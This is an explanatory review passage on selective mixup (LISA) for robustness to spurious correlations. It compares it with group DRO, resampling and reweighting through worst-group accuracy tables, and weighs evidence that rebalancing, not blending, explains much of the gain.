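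The LISA paper compares its method with several others that also use group labels. Upweighting gives small groups more influence, for example by drawing from every group equally often. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and uses these weights in the next training step. In-group mixup blends only examples that share both label and domain.

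The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a digit is a misleading clue to its class. In CelebA, the network classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In CivilComments, the network identifies toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups can mislead it.

| Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
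|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Plain mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| In-group mixup | 24.0 | 68.0 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Plain mixup, upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA is far ahead of plain mixup on three of the four datasets and has the highest worst-group accuracy on all but Waterbirds. But upweighting without any mixing achieves most of LISA's gain over standard training. On Waterbirds, upweighting gains 24.3 points, and LISA gains only 1.2 more. On the other datasets, LISA leads upweighting by 3.4 to 7.3 points.

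LISA's lead over group DRO is less certain. In their own experiments, Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, which would put LISA 2.2 points behind on Waterbirds and only 0.4 ahead on CelebA. Group DRO's results also depend on how it is trained. A large network can fit every training image, which leaves no group with a high loss to prioritise. Under ordinary settings, group DRO and standard training both had 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%.

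Yao and colleagues attribute LISA's gains to predictions that depend less on the domain. To test this, they tried to identify the domain from a network's outputs. On Colored MNIST, they succeeded 82.9% of the time after standard training, 92.3% after plain mixup and 58.4% after LISA. The difference between standard training (95.0%) and LISA (90.3%) was smaller on Waterbirds.

"Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation" also proves a result for a linear classifier on data from four Gaussian clusters, one for each combination of two labels and two domains. If label and domain are strongly correlated and even the small groups have enough examples, LISA has a lower worst-group error than standard training or plain mixup. Neither the theorem nor the test of domain dependence compares LISA with a classifier trained on rebalanced groups.

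### Choosing pairs also resamples the data

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, pointed out that restricting which examples can be paired changes how often each group appears in training, whether or not the examples are then blended.

Suppose a dataset has 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B, and each example gets a random partner from the other group. Each of the 100 pairs then contains one example from each group. The mixing weights average one half, so each group supplies 50% of the training data. An example from B appears in ten pairs on average, and an example from A in about 1.1.

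The result is the same for any starting proportions. If A's share is p, its share among the partners is 1 − p, and the average is

$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=\frac12.$$

With random partners, A's share among the partners is also p, so the average stays at p.

Teney and colleagues prove that, for more than two classes, pairing across classes makes the class proportions more even or leaves them unchanged, but doesn't necessarily make them equal. For example, class shares of 80%, 10% and 10% become about 49%, 26% and 26%.

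Applying LISA's rules to the Waterbirds counts gives the following shares of the training data.

| Group | Random pairs | Same label, different background | Same background, different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.6% | 37.1% |

The same-background rule gives the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 32 times their original influence. Each rule also removes the correlation between label and background before any images are blended, so drawing single images in the same proportions would remove it too.

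### Training on the pairs without blending them

To separate the effect of resampling from that of mixing, Teney and colleagues selected pairs in the usual way but put both examples into the batch unmixed. They then dropped half the examples at random to keep the batch the same size. Any difference from standard training must come from resampling. They ran this test on five datasets that had shown gains from selective mixing, usually with nine training runs per method.

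On Waterbirds, plain mixup did worse than standard training. The best rule for selective mixing paired examples with different labels and the same background, but it did no better than sampling all four groups equally often. Teney and colleagues conclude that resampling accounts for the whole gain on this dataset. Their main experiment trained only a linear classifier on features from a fixed network, so mixing could not improve the features, but they report similar results from training the whole network.

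On CivilComments, the same rule was again the best, and it worked better without blending. Nothing they tried beat equal sampling of the groups.

Mixing did help on the other three datasets, all of which involve changes over time:

- Yearbook contains school portraits from different periods, which a network classifies as male or female. Blending portraits of the same class clearly beat standard training. Same-class pairing leaves the proportions unchanged, so this gain must come from the blending. Combining it with equal sampling of the two classes gave the best result of all.
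- In the arXiv dataset, a network assigns papers to 172 subject categories from their titles. Plain mixup helped, selecting pairs without blending also helped, and the two gains roughly added up.
- In MIMIC-Readmission, a model predicts from hospital records whether a patient will return within 15 days. Plain mixup and resampling each helped a little. Once the researchers had balanced the classes directly, blending made almost no further difference.

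Resampling helps only if it moves the training proportions towards the weight each group carries in the test score. In MIMIC-Readmission, the larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data, and pairing across classes reduces its training share to about 50%. This is further from the test share than before, but an even split suits the score used for this dataset, which weights both classes equally. In the arXiv dataset, sampling all 172 categories equally overshot the test proportions so far that accuracy collapsed.

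Teney and colleagues found that classes were more evenly balanced in the test data than in the training data for all three datasets. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, measuring worst-group accuracy has a similar effect because it gives small groups as much importance as large ones. They predicted that selective mixing would do harm if the test data were less balanced than the training data. When they tested this by swapping Yearbook's training and test data, the methods that had raised accuracy lowered it.

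Teney and colleagues tested only the simplest form of selective mixing, and they used their own code after finding unexplained constants in the LISA implementation. In the 2023 paper, they attributed "much of" the improvement in earlier work to resampling, but they changed this to "some of" in the abstract of the 2024 conference version.

Resampling cannot explain some of LISA's other results. On three datasets with new domains at test time, Yao and colleagues blended images of the same class without regard to domain, which leaves every group's share unchanged. LISA still beat standard training by 6.8 points on Camelyon17 (the tumour dataset with slides from several hospitals), 3.2 on satellite images and 2.0 on microscope images of cells. The Camelyon17 gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the other two are better evidence that blending helps.

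### Plain mixup among many methods

*Change is Hard* (Yang et al.) compared 20 training methods, including plain mixup and LISA, on 12 datasets. When group labels were unavailable, plain mixup had an average worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, and standard training had 59.9%. LISA's results were identical to plain mixup's because it had no domains to choose between. In the same setting, methods that balanced the classes did better. Resampling, for example, reached 64.3%.

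Plain mixup's average combines large gains and losses on different datasets. It gained 8.4 points on Waterbirds but lost 5.0 on NICO++, a collection of photographs taken in different settings, and 4.3 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. The Waterbirds gain conflicts with the losses that Yao's and Teney's groups found. *Just Mix Once* (2022) also found that plain mixup did not improve worst-group performance on bird images. The studies tuned and selected their models differently, so plain mixup's effect on Waterbirds may depend on those choices.

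With group labels, LISA does much better. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on five of the datasets. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the misleading clue. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs in images with indoor and outdoor backgrounds. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the standard way and then retrains only its last layer on balanced data.

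| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 82.6 | 69.0 |
| Plain mixup | 78.2 | 57.8 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 70.3 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 79.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 80.0 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 85.6 | 80.7 |
| DFR | 91.0 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 81.0 |
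| LISA | 88.7 | 86.5 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 84.1 | 81.3 |

LISA has the highest average, but it leads reweighting by only 0.6 points, and reweighting does better on two of the five datasets. These are best-case figures for every method, because Yang and colleagues chose the models by their worst-group accuracy on the test data.

Another of their experiments, in which they balanced the data for only one part of the network at a time, supports the resampling account. On datasets with misleading correlations, balancing the data for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing it for the layers that extract features lowered it by 0.3. If the features are already good enough, a method can gain a lot by rebalancing alone.

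The methods differ in the group labels they need for training. Standard training and plain mixup need none. LISA, group DRO and balancing by group need one for every training example, and DFR needs them only for the smaller validation set on which it retrains the last layer. Researchers usually also use group labels to tune a method and decide when to stop training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

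Yang and colleagues found a substitute for that purpose that requires only ordinary labels. Choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class gave results an average of 2.4 points worse than choosing by worst-group accuracy on the test data, while choosing by overall accuracy gave results 10.2 points worse.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers mostly agree that rebalancing is hard to beat, but none of those below repeats the test of selecting pairs without blending them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews earlier work and recommends resampling and reweighting because they are competitive and fast and need no extra tuning. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) acknowledges that resampling often comes close to selective mixing, but cites evidence that mixup also improves the features a network learns.

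*Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) applies selective mixing to software that chooses exam questions for each student. Blending students from over-represented and balanced groups worked better than blending similar students within a group. But this comparison does not settle the dispute, because pairing across groups also changes each group's share of the training data. *Just Mix Once* has the same problem. Blending majority and minority examples of the same class worked better than blending random same-class examples, but only the majority–minority pairs give the minority more weight.

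Which images represent a rare group can matter as much as how often the group appears. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on selecting training data. A network trained on a random selection of Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Giving the random selection the same group proportions as the selection made by the paper's method raised this to 63.7%, still below the full method. With those proportions fixed, choosing easy examples gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones 52.2%. The paper did not test mixup, but a method that varied the images within a rare group could in principle improve on resampling alone.

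Resampling also has risks. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that worst-group accuracy can collapse when classes are balanced by repeating or upweighting examples from the smaller one. Discarding examples from the larger class avoids this but wastes data, so the paper proposes discarding only some of them and repeating examples from the smaller class. This compromise performed best on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. Blending might reduce memorisation of repeated images, because each copy would look different, but Teney's group found no such benefit in its Waterbirds experiments.

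Recent papers still often compare their methods with LISA. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports LISA's worst-group accuracies from the original paper and lists it among the methods that need group labels for both training and validation. Other recent work aims to avoid needing those labels. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several classifiers on top of one network and pushing each to use different features. On nine datasets, this often gave higher worst-group accuracy than the best earlier methods.
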